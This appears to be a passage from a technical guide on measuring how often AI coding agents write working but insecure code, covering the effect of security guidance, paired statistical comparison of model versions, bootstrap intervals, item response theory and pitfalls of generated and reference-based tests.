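Agents that score low on such tasks don't add the protection unasked, but they may still be able to write it. Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRECEPT*, using three agent tools running the model Qwen3.6 on short Python tasks. They ran each task five times with each kind of guidance and counted the programs that worked but failed a security test.

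| Guidance given to the agent | Working but insecure |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles in a published security guide | 24.2% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| A statement of what this task's code must check | 6.9% |

The agents could write most of the protections when told what to check. The study covers only one model and 27 tasks, and the reminder helped much less than it helped three of the four models in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. But the experiment suggests that benchmarks could report results more fairly by running each task twice, once as an ordinary request and once with the security policy stated. The first run would show what a user is likely to get, and the second would show what the model can write.

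### Comparing two versions of a model

A team that is considering a new model can compare it with the current one as follows:

1. **Give both models the same tasks.** They should also have the same agent tool, instructions and time limit. In SecProbe, GLM-5.3 passed 28.33% of its attempts with one tool and 26.91% with another, so a change of tool could look like a change in the model.
2. **Run each task several times.** A model can write safe code in one run and unsafe code in the next. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* ran each task once, so small differences between its models may be due to chance.
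3. **Compare the results task by task.** This removes much of the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others.
4. **Report each vulnerability class separately.** The report should include the tests' detection rate for each class, and it should count programs that don't work separately, because a program that does nothing passes every security test.
5. **Check the tests on both models.** An expert should review a random sample of passing and failing programs from each.
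6. **Use new tasks and inputs in the next round.** Both models must face the new ones.

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared models this way for ordinary code quality. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at including the imports and declarations its programs needed. ReCatcher doesn't test security, but a team could add security tests to the same design.

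The third step can make a large difference. Suppose two versions each attempt 200 tasks once, and all their programs work:

| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 120 | 20 |
| Old version unsafe | 10 | 50 |

The old version is unsafe on 60 tasks (30%) and the new one on 70 (35%). The 170 tasks on which they agree say nothing about which is safer. Let *b* be the 20 tasks on which only the new version is unsafe, *c* the 10 on which only the old one is, and *n* the total. The difference between the two rates and its standard error are:

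**difference = (b − c) / n = 5 percentage points**

**standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 2.7 percentage points**

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −0.3 to 10.3 points. It includes zero, so the result isn't conclusive. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of tasks, the interval would widen to −4.2 to 14.2 points. With 400 tasks and the same proportions, the paired interval would be 1.2 to 8.8 points, which would be good evidence that the new version is less safe on tasks like these.

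With several runs per task, the tester can calculate the share of runs in which each version produced unsafe code, take the difference between versions on each task, and average the differences. A bootstrap can then estimate a 95% interval for that average. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time. The interval is the middle 95% of these averages. The program should draw closely related tasks as a group. For example, the 450 tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* come from 150 vulnerabilities, so the program should draw vulnerabilities, each with its three tasks.

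The 32-model study showed that a class can get worse while the average improves. But a tester who checks 31 classes at the 95% level should expect one or two apparent changes by chance, so a change in a single class is a reason to run more tasks of that class before deciding.

New tasks matter because improvement on familiar ones may not carry over. Guo and colleagues had agents repair a vulnerability and then attempt another task in the same conversation. When the next task was a variant of the first, the rate of working but insecure code fell from 36.7% to 13.9%. When it was a different task with the same class of vulnerability, the rate didn't improve; it was 18.3% without the earlier repair and 20.0% with it. A team that kept using the same few tasks could see improvement on them and wrongly conclude that the agent had also improved on different tasks.

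Luo and colleagues used AI agents to write new tasks, at a cost of about $0.64 each. To compare agents that have attempted different tasks, they used item response theory, which testing organisations use for exams that adapt to each candidate. It estimates an ability *θ* for each agent, and for each task a difficulty *β* and a number *α* that says how sharply the task separates stronger agents from weaker ones:

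**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))**

SecProbe needed 140 tasks to estimate a new agent's ability to a set accuracy when it chose the most informative ones, compared with 181 when it chose them at random. This saves money, but a single ability score, like any average, can hide a decline in one vulnerability class. A team deciding whether to switch models should still run enough tasks in each class that matters to it.

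A provider may withdraw the old model before the next round of testing. The team should therefore save the programs each version wrote, so it can still run new test inputs on them.

### Reproducible results and other valid solutions

Generated tests may differ each time, so their measurements are harder to repeat than those from a fixed test suite. A team can avoid most of this problem by saving the generated inputs, the random seed and the version of the generator from each round of testing. To keep the tests out of training data while they are in use, the team can publish this material after the round ends, and anyone can then repeat the round exactly.

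A comparison between models is unfair if each solution faced different tests, even if those tests are saved. TestJack writes tests after reading a solution, so a model could score lower just because its solutions received more attention. Yao and colleagues describe a cheaper version that examines a random sample of solutions and runs every confirmed test on all the other solutions to the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the violations at 15.4% of the cost. Anyone using generated tests to rank models should run each confirmed test on every solution to the same task, even when cost is no concern.

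A reference solution is also only one valid way to do a task, so comparing patches with it may penalise harmless differences. The 51 patches that Wang and colleagues couldn't judge show how common this is. Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by having a model find tests that depend on details of the reference, such as the exact wording of an error message, and make them more general. They also run the tests on differently written patches that a panel of models considers equivalent to the reference, and loosen any test that one of these patches fails.

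Yao and colleagues use the reference in a more limited way. Their agent writes each test from the task description, and the test counts against a solution only if three conditions hold:

- the test checks something that the task requires
- the reference passes it
- the solution fails it

A second agent, instructed not to infer requirements from the reference, rejects tests that require more than the task does. When the description is ambiguous, TestJack can report a problem with the task instead of the solution. The first condition still depends on a model's reading of the task, so the 34.4% could include some valid solutions.

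The second condition can hide flaws because a reference that contains a vulnerability fails any correct test for it, and TestJack then discards the test. For example, if the reference were a faulty release of PyMdown Extensions, TestJack would discard the test that requests a file from a neighbouring directory. As with PatchGuru, a person should review every security test that the reference fails before discarding it.
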